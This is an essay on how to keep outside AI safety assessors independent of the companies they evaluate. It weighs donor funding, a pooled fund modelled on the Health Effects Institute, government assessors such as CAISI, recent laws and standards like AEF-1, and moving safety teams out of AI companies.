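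Donated money can still be tied to AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum's members and found that billionaires who had invested in AI companies also funded charities that supported the assessors. He asked how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the companies' environmental inspectors.

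The comparison fairly tests how the arrangement looks, but it is weak evidence that anyone has softened a finding. A donor with a stake in one AI company might even welcome a harsh report on its competitors. Many of these donors also funded AI safety because they feared the technology, and that fear could bias assessors towards alarm as easily as towards leniency. Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some of the donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, but said his point was about the structure and whether the public could trust it. An assessor that depends on a few like-minded donors will find it hard to convince people who distrust them.

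### How car makers and the government share a research institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston offers a way to take industry money without letting one company choose its assessor. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle pollution. Regulators and manufacturers often distrusted each other's research, so they agreed to pay for the institute's core work in roughly equal shares. The companies divide their half according to their sales. An independent board, first chaired by the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, runs the institute.

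At the institute, one committee of scientists selects and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with each report. The institute publishes both welcome and unwelcome findings, and doesn't recommend policies.

Its best-known test came after 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles in the air. The limits relied heavily on two studies that had linked the particles to early deaths. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers behind one study had promised to keep participants' records confidential. Harvard turned to the institute, which chose a new team, gave it access to the records and had a separate panel review its work. In 2000 the team reported that it had largely confirmed the original results. Because companies had helped pay for the work, they had trouble dismissing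 this unwelcome conclusion as EPA propaganda.

AI developers could set up a similar fund. Each company would contribute according to its spending on computing power, and the government would match the total. Suppose Anthropic paid in the $200 million a year it already expects to invest in evaluation. The fund, rather than Anthropic, would pick the assessors for the next Claude model and decide whether to rehire them. A second group would check their report before publication. An assessor who displeased Anthropic could still expect work on other companies' models.

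The institute's approach has limits as a model for AI. The reanalysis took about three years, and an AI company might release a dozen models in that time. The institute could also study air pollution without a car maker's consent, whereas AI assessors need the company to give them access. A 1977 law required car makers to show that new emission controls wouldn't create unreasonable health risks, so they had reason to fund research that the EPA would believe. AI companies would have less reason to pay into a fund unless a law gave them a similar burden of proof.

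### Separate bodies have parents too

Pooling the money gives the fund's sponsors joint influence over an assessor, much like that of a parent company. An industry body, such as the proposed SAFA, would belong to no single AI company. But its member companies could all benefit from a mild standard, and they would have influence over the body if they appointed its directors and approved its budget. Members would dislike a rule against releasing models with a certain fault if all their models had it. They might agree more readily on rules that small competitors would struggle to meet.

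Members of such a body would have some reason to report one another, since each would gain if a rival had to delay. But each would also expect the rival to report it next time, so they might agree to stay silent. The Health Effects Institute's history suggests that such an agreement would be less likely in a body with outside directors and money committed for several years.

A government assessor has political superiors instead of shareholders. The Trump administration renamed and reorganised the US AI Safety Institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and focuses largely on national security. Industry sources had told The New York Times that the administration sidelined CAISI. The administration was also considering a plan for intelligence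 and White House officials to oversee reviews of new models.

Civil servants at CAISI don't need an AI company to renew their contract, and the government has powers that no nonprofit can match. But a president's appointees can redirect their work or cut their budget. Informal reporting to the White House would add another risk, because officials could respond to early results without leaving a record. They might want a softer finding for a company they favoured, or a harsher one for a company that had refused them something. This is a realistic possibility, since the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after it refused the Pentagon's terms. CAISI would need an information barrier of its own, such as a rule that political officials receive a report only when its conclusions are final.

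### What laws and standards require of assessors

The companies' broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits the companies to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't set out how the reviews should work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI counts its four agreements towards the commitment.

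The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more detailed terms. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, MINT Research reported. A company can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important because there are so few assessors.

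Carly Tryens of AVERI objected that rules of this kind demand secure audits but give little guidance on how to carry them out. She favoured a secure enclave, a protected computer system where assessors can analyse a company's data under agreed limits without taking it away. This would address the fear of leaks that companies cite as a reason for restricting access, but it would not help assessors hear engineers' doubts.

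In 2026, Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside safety auditors, according to the California State Senate. Congress is still debating its own proposals. Under the FRONTIER Act, experts outside the labs would judge whether a company's safety framework kept catastrophic risks within acceptable limits, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Supporters hope the bill would create a market for such work and draw engineers out of the AI companies. But if companies could choose among competing verifiers, some verifiers might attract business by being lenient, so a bill would need to control how companies select them. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

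For now, the most specific rules on assessors' independence are in AEF-1, which the assessors wrote for themselves. The developer may not control the assessor, and the assessor must disclose potential conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found several gaps in these rules. AEF-1 includes a question about whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none specifically about recent jobs or pending offers. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time, and could still correctly answer no to AEF-1's question, although METR disclosed the job talks in its report.

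The standard also has light rules on competitors. It bars the developer from controlling its assessor, but if a rival developer owns part of the assessor, it requires only disclosure. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and if it still has that stake, Goodfire could assess OpenAI under AEF-1 as long as it told readers about the investment. When two American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned. An assessor could similarly let people with ties to a competitor run tests but keep them out of the final judgement.

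### Moving the whole safety team out

An AI company could go further than inviting in outside assessors by moving its own safety team to a separate organisation. Suppose OpenAI transferred 100 evaluators to a new nonprofit with its own board and enough money for five years, and their shares were exchanged for cash. OpenAI could no longer reorganise them, and they would lose nothing if a launch failed. They could hire their own lawyers and publish disagreements with OpenAI without fear of being fired. If they also assessed Anthropic's and Google's models, they might notice if one company's safeguards were much weaker than the others'. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the evaluators would also have less reason to hide early information from executives.

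The evaluators would start with inside knowledge, but it would soon go out of date. After two years, the engineers they knew would be working with new methods, and many would have changed jobs. An employee who hears about a strange test result can open the logs that afternoon, while the nonprofit might have to negotiate for access first, as the auditors Balesni watched were doing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. OpenAI could promise more in a contract, but its staff would still decide how quickly to answer questions and whether to mention something nobody had asked about.

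The larger loss would be the power to stop a launch. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's analysis, selling a business unit passes its decisions to a new owner. But the decision to release a model doesn't belong to the safety team, so moving the team out would leave that decision with the company. Inside OpenAI, an evaluator can try to persuade an executive or take a concern to the SSC, which can halt a release. The separate nonprofit could publish a warning, but perhaps only after OpenAI had redacted it, and the warning wouldn't stop customers from using the model. Executives might also feel less responsible for dangers that another organisation had been set up to find.

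A spin-out would therefore weaken safety at most companies if nothing else changed. That would change if a law barred the release of a powerful model until an accredited assessor had examined it, with a minimum testing period and a right of appeal to a regulator. The company would then have to cooperate in order to sell its product, much as a drug company has to satisfy its regulator. Assessors could still make mistakes or give in to pressure, but the company couldn't avoid scrutiny by delaying its answers. The law would also hold up some harmless models, possibly for a long time because the field has so few specialists.

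Even with that law, a company would need its own safety researchers to catch faults during training. It makes more sense to keep those researchers in the company and move out only the people who do the final assessment, perhaps a few dozen.

OpenAI's SSC could try a version of this without waiting for Congress. It could refuse to finish its review of a model until an outside assessor had sent it a complete, unredacted report. This would give the assessor some of the committee's power to delay a release, and give OpenAI's executives a reason to answer the assessor's questions quickly. The committee would have to choose the assessor and pay it with money those executives don't control, which the OpenAI Foundation is rich enough to provide.
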